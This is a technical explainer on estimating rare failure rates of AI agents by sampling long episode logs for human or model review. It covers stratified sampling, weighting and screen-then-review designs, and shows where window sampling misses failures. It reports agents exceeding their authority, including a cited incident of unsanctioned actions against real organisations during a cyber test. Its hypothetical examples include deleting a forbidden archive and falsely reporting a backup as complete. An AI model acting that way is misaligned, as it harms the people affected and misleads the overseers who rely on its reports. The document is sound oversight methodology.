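# Estimating rare failures of AI agents from samples of long episodes when their behaviour changes

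## What is being estimated, and what an estimate assumes

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task one action at a time, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a company's database. Agents now run for hours and in very large numbers, and nobody reads most of what they do. Anyone who wants to know how often agents do something badly wrong has to estimate it from the part that people have read.

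An *episode* is one complete run of an agent on a task, from the instruction to the end. A *step* is one action together with what the agent observes in return. In the notation of *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), the history after t steps is the task x followed by the pairs (a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ, oₜ) of actions and observations, and the run ends after at most B steps, the step budget. A *failure* is an event that the people running the agent have defined in advance as unacceptable. Typical examples given by Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* are leaking a service's access keys, deleting an important database and installing a malicious package. An episode fails if it contains at least one such event, even if the agent completes its task. Leaving the task unfinished does not by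 itself count as a failure.

The *failure rate* is the share of episodes that fail, and the *population* is the full set of episodes that a claim covers, such as everything an agent did in March. The rate covers only the kinds of failure defined in advance. Li and colleagues separately estimate the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. That chance falls as testing finds more kinds.

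### What 3,000 clean episodes establish

Suppose a company's agents run a million episodes in a month. Reviewers pick 3,000 of them at random, read each from start to end, and find no failure. (A million a month is not an extravagant figure: IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in five months.)

If p is the failure rate and n is the number of episodes read, one randomly chosen episode is clean with probability 1 − p, and all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which all n episodes would be clean 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With n = 3,000, the bound is 0.1%, which for a million episodes a month is up to 1,000 failures a month.

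One can reach the same number by counting. If 1,000 episodes failed, each had a 3 in 1,000 chance of landing in the sample, and the chance that the reviewers missed every one is 0.997 to the power 1,000, or about 5%. The same sum for other numbers of failures shows how much the clean sample rules out:

| Failing episodes in the month | Chance that 3,000 random readings find none |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 97% |
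| 100 | 74% |
| 300 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.01% |

So the reviewers can more or less exclude 3,000 failures a month, but they have almost no basis for choosing between 10 and 100. To exclude 10 or more failures a month with the same 95% confidence, they would have to read about 260,000 episodes, roughly a quarter of the month's total. The 95% means that, if the true rate were 0.1% or higher, a sample of this size would contain no failures at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.1%.

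*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces the "rule of three" in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its use in drug regulation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for samples above 30, to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. Another medical guide, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, presents the rule and also asks how thorough the methods for detecting the event were, which matters just as much for agents. If reviewers notice only half of the failures in the episodes they read, the bound doubles, to 0.2% or 2,000 failures a month. The calculations here assume that a careful reading is correct. Screening every episode cheaply and then reviewing a selection carefully requires a different calculation.

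### Per step, per hour, per episode

An agent's failure rate can be measured per step, per hour or per episode, and each gives a different number. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps an hour, works in four-hour episodes of 200 steps, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing at each step. Its failure rate is 0.001% per step, about 0.05% per hour and about 0.2% per episode. If the company now gives it 20-hour tasks, the rate per episode rises to about 1%, although the agent is no more likely to fail at any given step.

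That conversion depends on a constant *hazard*, the chance of failing in the next step (or hour) given no failure so far. The 3,000 clean episodes, at 200 steps each, contain 600,000 clean steps, so applying the rule of three to steps would give an upper bound of one in 200,000 per step. For 200-step episodes, this is the earlier bound in different units. Very little evidence supports using it as a forecast for 1,000-step episodes, because nobody has observed the agent past step 200.

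*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) models each attempt by an agent as ending the run properly, ending it with an action outside the agent's authority, or leaving it running. With no limit on attempts, an agent with a 1% chance of each ending per attempt and an agent with a 10% chance of each both exceed their authority in half of their runs. With a limit of ten attempts, they do so in 9.2% and 44.6% of runs, respectively. A rate measured at one limit therefore should not be used as the hazard per attempt, and it cannot predict the rate at another limit unless one knows how the hazards behave. Bouke audited 102 multi-step agent-safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026 and found none that published everything needed to estimate the whole process.

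An estimate also depends on how much progress the agent keeps after a mistake. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task, where the bad event is the agent's success. Testers split the task into milestones and try the agent at each one separately. In one example, there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten tries at each. If every mistake sends the agent back to the beginning, the paper's analytic bound puts the risk that it completes the task below 1%, at 97.5% confidence, for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the same test results support that claim for only up to 10 attempts.

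The calculation also requires that the agent's chance of success at each milestone never exceed the rate measured in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. It is not enough for this to hold on average. Suppose that some hidden circumstance makes every attempt succeed in 1% of campaigns, and that every attempt fails in the rest. Single attempts, each from a fresh campaign, would then succeed 1% of the time. Multiplying these rates would give a 0.01% chance of reaching two milestones in a row, but the true chance is 1%.

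### Two assumptions, and two kinds of change

"None of the 3,000 failed" describes the sample. "At most about 1,000 of the million failed" is an inference from the sample, and "next month will be no worse" extends that inference to future episodes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, insist on this distinction between description and inference for attack tests on AI systems. They treat the success rate measured in such a test as an estimate, possibly a bad one, of some further quantity, whereas people often compare these rates as if they were themselves the quantity of interest.

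Getting from the 3,000 to the million requires a *representative* sample, one from which the population's failure rate can be estimated without systematic error. Episodes selected at random from the complete log meet this requirement, but episodes selected because users complained about them or because their logs survived do not. Random sampling from a finished log doesn't require the episodes to be independent of one another, because the only randomness is in which episodes are selected. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to agents, has bounds of this kind, based on random sampling without replacement. It treats independence between episodes as a separate hypothesis, which can fail when episodes share servers or an environment. That hypothesis does matter for claims about the future. If one faulty tool can make thousands of episodes fail on the same day, a month in which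 the tool worked is weak evidence about the next month.

An estimate from this month applies to next month only if behaviour is *stationary*, meaning that its probabilities do not change with time. Researchers who derive bounds usually state this assumption. In the basic version of their method, for instance, Li and colleagues draw test inputs independently from a fixed distribution of use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the link between their tests and deployment the "transport assumption" and point out that these tests do not check it.

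Behaviour can change on two different time scales. One is within a single long episode, as the agent's history grows and its earlier mistakes pile up. *DeLoop* (2026), a study of agents that repeat actions, found in a small measurement that looping actions made up 22.3% of the baseline agent's steps at positions 5 to 9 and 32.8% at positions 10 to 14. Looping is not a failure in the sense used here, and part of the rise may come from selection, since episodes that go well tend to end early and the later positions then contain a larger share of troubled ones. Either way, we cannot use the early steps as a guide to the later ones.

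Failure rates can also change over weeks of use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model deployments at OpenAI. For the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though the reverse was true for the categories with the largest changes. Changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions that the company gives the model) during each deployment complicate the comparison, and these were chats, not long agent runs. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a rate stays constant until the next model release. Williams and colleagues list new applications, new third-party tools, world events and the seasons among the things that shift usage. A failure rate depends on an agent's tasks and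 surroundings as well as the agent itself, so it can change while the model stays the same.

A random sample of whole episodes averages over everything that happens between the first step and the last, so the monthly bound stays valid when the hazard rises during an episode, provided that reviewers read to the end. A rising hazard makes the bound unreliable if reviewers read only the openings or if tasks get longer. Change over weeks also leaves the bound on the past month valid, but it can make that bound useless for the present. Suppose an update arrived at the start of the last week. Only about 750 of the 3,000 readings come from after it, so the bound on the rate since the update is 3/750, or 0.4%, four times the monthly figure. There are no readings yet for an update that arrives tomorrow. Statistical methods for changing rates can improve on this only by assuming something about how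 fast the rates change.

### How far current tests get

Developers make safety claims before a model has had a month of use, and much of their evidence comes from red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of the model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives three conditions for applying a red-teaming result to deployment. There must be enough data to tell a real difference from noise. The test inputs must represent those the model receives in deployment. Good behaviour must extend beyond the particular test items. For example, a model that refuses a request must also refuse it when it is put in the past tense or in another language.

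For the first condition, Kaur applied the same (1 − p)ⁿ calculation to eight widely used test suites of 250 to 2,100 items each. If the true rate of harm is 1%, a suite needs 299 items to bring the chance of a clean run below 5%, and seven of the eight are large enough. At 0.1%, it needs 2,995 items, and none is large enough. A model with a 0.1% rate would have a 59% chance of getting through all 520 prompts of AdvBench, one of the best-known suites, without a harmful answer. At one in 100,000, a suite needs about 300,000 items, three times the most Kaur considers feasible. Comparing two models takes more items than testing one, and detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% with 80% reliability takes about 3,700 items per model.

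Kaur rightly does not conclude that the suites are worthless, since a clean run on AdvBench supports an upper bound of 0.57%, which is worth publishing. Kaur also argues that at a 1% rate a clean run is stronger evidence than a single observed harm. This is correct but less striking than it sounds, because a model with a 1% rate should produce about five harms in 520 prompts, so a single harm would also point towards a lower rate.

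These sample sizes somewhat overstate how much information the suites carry, because they treat the items as independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model tends to respond to all of them alike. With 25 prompts to a template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, a suite carries about as much information as one with 29% as many independent items. The same problem appears in published results. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and Kaur notes that nobody can recover the rate per response from those figures. For agents, the sample size should be the number of episodes. Kaur similarly counts an expert's hundred attacks as one trial when the expert adapts each attack to the last.

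On the second condition, Kaur compared the prompts in two suites with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison is little evidence of how well the suites match real attacks. Whatever the similarity, a test that finds no failures puts no limit on how often the harm happens in use if the harm occurs only in situations that the test almost never includes.

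Kaur's mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and its harm rates are assumed rather than measured. The eight suites also measure different things, and one checks whether models refuse harmless requests. The comparison with the imaginary fleet is still useful. The fleet's 3,000 readings outnumber the items in any of the eight suites, and because they are drawn at random from real use, they meet the second condition for the month in question without further argument. The third condition hardly applies, because there are no test items to generalize from. It remains uncertain whether next month will resemble this one.

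Theory can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but not whether a given agent satisfies them. Experiments where researchers already know where the failures are can test whether a method recovers the right rate, at least on the tasks they chose. Records of deployed agents bear most directly on the rate people care about, but they contain only the failures that somebody caught, under the conditions at the time.

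## Theory: drawing one sample from long episodes

Suppose for now that the agent is stationary, so that an episode of a given kind is as likely to fail on the last day of the month as on the first. One failure rate then describes the month, and one sample can estimate it. The accuracy of the estimate still depends on which episodes the reviewers read and how much of each. Some ways of choosing what to read give a wrong estimate no matter how much the reviewers read.

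### Simple and stratified samples

In a simple random sample, every episode in the log has the same chance of selection, and the estimated failure rate is the share of the n sampled episodes that failed. Its *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth over repeated samples, is about √(p(1 − p)/n) when the sample is a small part of the log, where p is the true failure rate. Suppose 500 of the month's million episodes failed. A sample of 3,000 contains 1.5 failures on average, and each failure found adds about 333 to the estimated total. The standard error of that total is about 408 failures, almost as large as the true count of 500.

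A sample of "typical" episodes can't replace a random one. In 1926 the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani had to choose which part of the 1921 census to preserve. They chose 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the sample would match the national averages on several characteristics. It matched those averages well, but the averages of other characteristics often agreed poorly, and the distributions agreed even less. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, used the case to argue for random selection, because it lets an investigator calculate how far off an estimate may be without knowing anything about the population. Reviewers who pick agent episodes of average length and average tool use have the same problem as Gini and Galvani, because matching on those characteristics doesn't ensure that the sample's failure rate matches the overall rate.

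Evidence from other episodes is also a weak substitute for labelling some of the episodes being evaluated. In simulations, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) corrected an automatic judge using error rates estimated from separate, hand-labelled episodes. The mean absolute error was 0.188 with 600 labels and still 0.077 with 4,800. It fell to about 0.02 when the paper instead labelled a random 12% of the episodes being evaluated and combined those labels with the judge's scores. The paper did not compare how many labels the two approaches used, so its accuracy results do not show which approach needs less labelling.

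Stratified sampling uses information that reviewers have about every episode before reading any. They divide the log by this information into groups, called strata, then draw a random sample from each and average the samples' failure rates, weighted by the size of each stratum. Suppose the agent could write to a production database in 50,000 of the million episodes, and that 400 of the 500 failures are among them. The other 950,000 episodes contain the remaining 100.

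Neyman worked out how to divide a fixed number of readings. Each stratum should get a share proportional to N × S, where N is its size and S is the standard deviation of the outcome within it. For an outcome that is either failure or no failure, S is √(p(1 − p)), which is close to √p when failures are rare. The rule gives the third row below:

| How reviewers divide 3,000 readings | Database episodes | Other episodes | Standard error (failures) |
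| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple random sample | about 150 | about 2,850 | 408 |
| In proportion to size | 150 | 2,850 | 407 |
| In proportion to N × S | 941 | 2,059 | 259 |
| Nearly all on database episodes | 2,850 | 150 | 800 |

Sampling each stratum in proportion to its size barely improves precision when failures are rare. *Stratified Sampling Examples* (Junker, 2012) shows why with urns of coloured balls. If three urns hold 10%, 20% and 30% yellow balls, drawing equally from each is no more precise than drawing from the mixture, but if they hold 10%, 50% and 90%, it reduces the variance by 38%. Strata with failure rates of 0.8% and 0.01% are like the first set of urns, because both rates are close to zero.

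Neyman's rule does much better, and a simple random sample would need about 7,400 readings to match it. The rule still assigns more than two-thirds of the readings to the stratum with a fifth of the failures, because a small error in that stratum's rate is multiplied by its 950,000 episodes. Reviewers who instinctively read almost nothing but database episodes get twice the standard error of a simple random sample. Neyman warned that a wrong adjustment can be worse than sampling each stratum in proportion to its size, and he recommended proportional sampling when a survey serves many purposes. A team watching for ten unrelated kinds of failure has such a survey, because each kind has its own best allocation.

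If reading time differs between strata, each stratum's share of the readings should be proportional to N × S/√C, where C is the time one reading takes. SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure* gives this formula. If database episodes take four times as long to read as the others, their share falls from 31% to 19%.

S depends on the failure rate, which is what the reviewers want to find out. The usual solution is to estimate S from a pilot, a small first sample from each stratum. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), on checking models' outputs by hand, uses pilots of ten. Ten correct outputs would imply a standard deviation of zero and no further checks in that stratum, so the method adds half a correct output and half an incorrect one to every pilot. This prevents the estimate from being zero, but such a small pilot still provides very little information about rare failures. Ten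 database episodes would all be clean 92% of the time. Both strata would then usually get the same estimated standard deviation, 0.21, and the allocation would again be roughly proportional.

*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a theoretical result that noise from a small pilot can make Neyman's rule less efficient than an equal split. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes updating the allocation as results come in. It draws each stratum's standard deviation at random from the range still consistent with the data, so that strata with uncertain standard deviations keep receiving readings.

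Reported gains on language models are modest. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), equal and proportional allocation each reduced mean squared error by about 9% compared with uniform sampling, and an approximation to Neyman's rule reduced it by about 16%. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that up to 12.9% fewer human reviews are needed when an automatic judge predicts people's ratings well in one stratum and poorly in another. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) reports that allocating by a score's uncertainty helps when that uncertainty tracks real variation in people's verdicts. Gains are larger when failures are rare and concentrated, as in the table, but only if reviewers already know roughly where the failures are.

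### The weighted estimate

A stratified sample gives episodes in different strata different chances of selection. Reviewers can also give each episode its own inclusion probability, for example one that rises with the number of files the agent deleted. The plain share of failures in such a sample would overstate the rate, because it contains too many risky episodes. The weighted estimate corrects this by counting each reviewed episode as 1/πᵢ episodes, where πᵢ is the inclusion probability of episode i. Let yᵢ be 1 if episode i failed and 0 if it did not. The estimated number of failures in the log is the sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the reviewed episodes, and dividing by the number of episodes in the log gives the estimated rate. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, from *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952).

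The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated samples. The proof uses an indicator, written δᵢ in the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling*, that equals 1 if episode i is in the sample and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the sum of δᵢyᵢ/πᵢ over the whole log. Only δᵢ is random, and its average is πᵢ because πᵢ is the probability that episode i is in the sample. Each term therefore averages πᵢyᵢ/πᵢ = yᵢ, and the sum averages the true number of failures.

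The proof holds however agents fail and whether or not episodes are independent, but it requires every πᵢ to be above zero and the reviewers to know πᵢ for the episodes they read. In practice, this means logging the probability when an episode is selected, as *PinSieve* (2026), a content-checking system, does for its audits.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one sample. In the month with 500 failures, suppose reviewers read database episodes with probability 1 in 25 and the others with probability 1 in 950, again about 3,000 readings in all. They should find about 16 failures among the database episodes. Each counts as 25, so together they add about 400 to the estimate. Each failure found among the other episodes counts as 950. About 90% of samples contain none of those 100 failures and give an estimate near 400. The other 10% contain at least one and give an estimate of about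 1,350 or more, with a single episode supplying 70% of the 1,350. The estimates average to the correct 500 over all samples, but hardly any single sample gives an estimate close to 500.

The statistician Basu made the same point with a story about a circus, which *The Circus Example* reproduces. The owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing only one, preferably Sambo, who is of average size. The circus statistician insists on a random draw and gives Sambo a probability of 99/100 and every other elephant 1/4,900. If Sambo is drawn, the weighted estimate for the whole herd is 100/99 of his weight. If the big elephant Jumbo is drawn, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The probabilities had nothing to do with the elephants' weights, and the method works well only when the cases that contribute most to the total are also the most likely to be selected.

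One remedy is to limit the weights. The *PinSieve* engineers clip extreme weights, and *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling* modifies the smallest inclusion probabilities, which adds some bias but lowers the mean squared error. For rare failures the bias can be severe. With a cap of 100 in the example, each failure among the other episodes counts as 100 instead of 950, and the estimate for that stratum averages about a tenth of the true value. Designing the sample to avoid tiny probabilities is better. The allocation by Neyman's rule has weights of about 53 and 461, and its standard error is 259 failures, compared with 323 for the allocation in this example.

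### Many steps from few episodes

Reviewers of long episodes often read short runs of consecutive steps, called windows, instead of whole episodes. Windows from one episode share a task, a set of tools and any mistakes the agent made at the start, so their results tend to agree, and the twentieth window adds less information than the first.

The *design effect* measures the loss. Suppose reviewers read m windows from each episode, the verdict on each window has variance σ², and the verdicts on any two windows from the same episode have correlation r. The sum of an episode's m verdicts has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their mean, (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]. If the verdicts were independent, this variance would be σ²/m. The design effect is the ratio of the two, 1 + (m − 1)r. For 20 windows from each of 100 episodes and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 19 × 0.3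 = 6.7. The 2,000 windows therefore give an estimate about as precise as 2,000/6.7, or about 300, independent windows would.

More windows from the same 100 episodes would barely help, since the effective number can never exceed 100/0.3, or 333. Reading two windows from each of 1,000 episodes works much better, giving an effective number of about 1,540. Neyman gave the same advice about census districts. He preferred 3,000 small units to 30 large ones, and compared using the large ones to staking £100 on a single bet instead of making a hundred bets of £1. Covering more episodes does take reviewers of agents longer, because they have to learn what each new task is about before they can judge a window from it.

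The survey statistician Leslie Kish multiplied this design effect by a second factor for unequal weights, and Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999) derived the product from a statistical model in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*. For n observations with weights w, the second factor is n × Σw²/(Σw)². For the sample with weights of 25 and 950 it is 2.7, which would make the 3,000 readings only as informative as 1,100 equally weighted ones. Yet that sample is more precise than a simple random one, with a standard error of 323 failures against 408. The model assumes that every observation has the same variance, but here the episodes with large weights hardly vary. Kish's factor is therefore a poor guide when reviewers deliberately read more of the risky episodes.

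Clustering also affects what a count of failures means. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The failure rate per episode is 10/122, or 8%. Dividing 19 by 122 gives an average of 0.16 actions per run, but this does not mean that 16% of runs went wrong. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run out of 35. AISI states that the 19 "were not separate incidents" and traces most of them to one sustained line of activity. The ten runs were not fully independent either, because some agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left on GitHub.

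### What a window can miss

Consider a 500-step episode with a failure that a reviewer can recognise only by seeing five particular consecutive steps. A 50-step window can start at any of 451 positions. If the failure is not close to either end of the episode, 46 of those positions include all five steps, so one random window catches it 46/451 of the time, or about 10%. Ten random windows amount to as much reading as the whole episode and still miss it about a third of the time, because they overlap and leave gaps. The chance also falls as the evidence spreads out:

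| Consecutive steps needed to recognise the failure | Chance that one 50-step window contains them all |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 11% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 25 | 6% |
| 45 | 1% |
| 51 or more | 0 |

If reviewers read one such window from each of 3,000 episodes and find nothing, the zero-failure bound for five-step failures is about 1%, not 0.1%. Reading 300 episodes in full, which is also 150,000 steps, would give the same bound. Excerpts therefore require about as much reading as whole episodes for brief, self-contained failures, but whole episodes are more efficient for failures that take longer to recognise.

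A randomly chosen window is less likely to include a failure near either end of the episode. Only one of the 451 windows includes all of steps 1 to 5, and only one includes all of the last five steps, when an agent deleting its temporary files might also delete something else. Reviewers can fix this by allowing windows to extend past the ends of the episode. There are then 541 possible positions, and every five-step failure has an 8.5% chance of falling entirely within the chosen window.

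An unweighted count also understates failures in long episodes, because a window of fixed length covers a smaller share of them. Averaged over positions, one 50-step window catches a five-step failure 48% of the time in a 100-step episode, 9% in a 500-step episode and 2% in a 2,000-step episode. Surveys that interview one person per household have the same problem. If a household is selected, a person living alone is certain to be interviewed, while a member of a family of five has one chance in five. Gabler and colleagues use households as their example of weighting. The same correction works for episodes if reviewers count each failure they find as 1 divided by the chance that the window would have caught it.

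No weight can help when that chance is zero. Suppose the user writes at step 3 that the agent must not touch the archive, and the agent deletes the archive at step 400. A reviewer who sees only a window around step 400 sees an ordinary deletion. Only 3 of the 451 possible windows include step 3, so two random windows would cover both steps about 0.15% of the time, and the reviewer would still have to connect them. Giving the reviewer the original instructions with every window solves this case, but it does not help if the agent reads at step 120 that a backup has failed and reports at step 480 that the backup is complete. To estimate how often such failures happen, someone has to follow episodes from start to finish.

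### Sampling by step, hour or moment

Some selection methods favour long episodes without anyone intending it. If reviewers pick a random step from the log and read the episode it belongs to, an episode of 1,000 steps is ten times as likely to be chosen as one of 100. Picking a random hour of agent activity, or looking at whatever is running at a given time, favours episodes that run for many hours.

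Suppose 9,000 episodes last one hour each and fail 0.1% of the time, while 1,000 last 20 hours each and fail 2% of the time. That makes 29 failures in 10,000 episodes, a rate of 0.29%. Now suppose we sample by choosing an hour at random and taking the episode it falls in. The long episodes account for 20,000 of the 29,000 hours, so we pick one 69% of the time. The failure rate in such a sample averages 1.4%, nearly five times the true rate. If failures instead tend to end episodes early, failed episodes are short and sampling by the hour finds too few of them.

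To correct the bias, reviewers weight each selected episode by one divided by its length. They then divide the total weight of the failed episodes by the total weight of all the selected episodes. In the example, a long episode comes up 20 times as often as a short one and counts one-twentieth as much, which brings the estimate back to 0.29%. Reviewers have to measure length in steps if they drew steps and in hours if they drew hours, because an agent that waits ten hours for a program to compile has a long duration but few steps. If a selected episode is still running, they have to wait until it ends to know its length and whether it fails. If the same episode can come up more than once, the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator applies. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* covers both this estimator and the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

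Reviewers may want to favour long episodes if they expect failures there. *Other Topics in Survey Sampling* gives a simple procedure for this. The reviewer picks an episode at random, then picks a random number between 1 and the length of the longest episode in the log. If the number is no larger than the chosen episode's length, the reviewer keeps the episode, and otherwise starts again. The same weights then recover the rate per episode.

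### Episodes with no chance of selection

A company that stores or reviews only completed episodes misses those that crashed, ran out of steps or were stopped by an alarmed user. Suppose 20,000 of the month's million episodes never finish and 5% of them fail, while only 0.05% of the completed ones do. The month then contains about 1,490 failures, but a random sample of completed episodes would give an estimate of about 500. A larger sample would make reviewers more confident in that estimate without correcting it. Cutting off the log at midnight on the last day of the month has a similar effect, because it drops long episodes that are still running. The company can avoid both problems by defining the population as all episodes that started in the month and following each to its end.

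Husain and Shankar (2025) point out in their guide for developers, *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, that complaints leave out failures users do not notice or do not report. A user may be pleased with an episode in which the agent also leaked an access key, and many agents run with no user watching. They recommend targeted searches to find examples of rare failures and work out how to define them, with some random episodes in every batch to catch what the targeting misses.

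Reviewers can combine user complaints and a random sample in one estimate by treating the episodes with complaints as a stratum. Suppose users complain about 2,000 episodes in the month. Reviewers read all of these and find 100 failures, each with a weight of one. They also read 1,000 of the other 998,000 episodes, chosen at random, and find none. The weighted estimate is 100 failures, but the 95% upper bound on failures that nobody complained about is about 3,000. To lower that bound, reviewers have to read more of the episodes without complaints.

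## Theory: a cheap screen followed by careful review

A *coarse screen* is a cheap, fallible check that either flags an episode or lets it pass, such as a search for deletion commands or a small language model that skims each transcript. Unlike users' complaints, it can cover every episode in the log. A *fine review* is a careful reading by a person or a strong model, whose verdict is treated as correct. A screen's *sensitivity* is the share of failing episodes that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of failure-free episodes that it flags.

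### The two-stage estimate

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 episodes failed, and that the screen flags 2,000 episodes, including 80 of the failures. Its sensitivity is 80%. Its false-positive rate is only 1,920/99,900, or 1.92%, but 24 of every 25 flags are false alarms. Reviewers who read only the flagged episodes will miss the other 20 failures, however carefully they read, because those are among the 98,000 unflagged episodes. The reviewers therefore read all 2,000 flagged episodes and a random 3,000 of the unflagged ones.

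Let a be the number of failures they find among the flagged episodes and c the number they find in the unflagged sample. Each flagged episode has a weight of 1, and each sampled unflagged episode has a weight of w = 98,000/3,000, or about 32.7. The unbiased Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the number of failures is therefore a + wc.

All of the sampling error comes from the unflagged episodes. Each missed failure is in the sample with probability 1/w and then counts as w, so it adds a variance of w² × (1/w) × (1 − 1/w) = w − 1 to the estimate. With M missed failures, the total variance is close to M(w − 1), or roughly Mw when w is large. Here Mw is 20 × 32.7 ≈ 653, so the standard error is about 26 failures, or 26% of the 100 in the log. If reviewers instead chose all 5,000 episodes at random from the whole log, w would be 20 and all 100 failures would contribute, giving a variance of 2,000 and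 a relative standard error of 45%. The design comparisons below use w − 1, which lowers the two relative errors to 25% and 44%. A purely random sample would need about 13,600 readings to match the two-stage design's standard error.

*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) derives the estimate and its exact variance for hospitals, where an algorithm searches patients' records for a disease and clinicians check the charts. It also deals with samples that contain no unflagged failures, which are common when failures are rare. In the example, there is a 54% chance that the sample of 3,000 unflagged episodes contains no failures, which gives an estimate of 80. One failure (34% of samples) gives 113, and two or more give at least 145.

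When c is zero, the usual formula for estimating the variance from the sample also gives zero, as though the reviewers were certain that the screen had missed nothing. Tang and colleagues replace it with an exact upper bound. The rule of three gives nearly the same thing: 3/3,000 of 98,000 is 98, so up to 98 missed failures are compatible with the clean sample. The month may have had anywhere from 80 to 178 failures, and the screen's sensitivity may be as low as 45%. (Tang and colleagues leave 2.5% in the tail instead of 5%, which raises the 98 to 118.)

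Reviewers also have to keep the two groups separate in their calculations. If they pool all 5,000 readings, they find about 81 failures, a rate of 1.6%, which is sixteen times the true rate. Pooling also makes the screen's sensitivity look like 99%. Statisticians call this verification bias. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, credit a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes with showing that when the screen's result affects which cases are verified, the analysis has to account for it.

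Their history of the two-stage idea starts earlier, with Tenenbein's 1970 paper on "double sampling". Tenenbein considered two measuring devices, an expensive one that always classifies correctly and a cheap one that makes mistakes. The investigator applies the cheap device to N units and the expensive one to a random n of them. Tenenbein worked out the values of N and n that give the most precision for a fixed cost. To estimate the total number of true cases, the investigator finds the share of true cases among the checked units for each result of the cheap device, multiplies it by the number of units with that result, and adds up the products.

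Tenenbein's design selects the n units for review without using the screen's results, which wastes most of the screen's value when failures are rare. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* gives a formula for designs of this kind. If an estimate would need n* human reviews without a screen, screening more episodes can reduce that number towards n*(1 − ρ²) but no further, where ρ is the correlation between the screen's results and the reviewers' verdicts. If ρ² = 0.7 and 200 reviews would be needed without a screen, 65 are enough when a model has judged 2,000 items. In the example with 100 failures, ρ² is only 0.03 because nearly all flags are false alarms, so the screen can reduce the number of reviews by at most 3%. Almost all of the two-stage design's gain therefore comes from reviewing flagged episodes at a much higher rate than unflagged ones.

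### Correcting the flag count by arithmetic

If somebody has already measured the screen's error rates, it is tempting to skip this month's reviews and correct the number of flags instead. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the standard adjustment. Let p be the failure rate, s the screen's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. The share of episodes flagged, q, consists of true and false alarms:

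q = sp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives p = (q − f)/(s − f). In the example, q is 2%, so p = (2% − 1.922%)/(80% − 1.922%) = 0.1%, which is correct. The formula is undefined when s equals f, because a screen that flags failures and clean episodes equally often provides no information about the rate.

The weak point is the subtraction. Real failures add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the share flagged, and small errors in f swamp that difference:

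| False-positive rate used in the correction | Corrected number of failures |
| --- | --- |
| 1.80% | 256 |
| 1.90% | 128 |
| 1.922% (the true value) | 100 |
| 2.00% | 0 |
| 2.10% | −128 |

An error in sensitivity affects the estimate much less. Using 60% instead of 80% gives 134 failures. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) found the same pattern in simulations of disease testing. The false-positive rate accounts for most of the gap between the observed and true rates when prevalence is very low, and sensitivity accounts for most of it when prevalence is very high.

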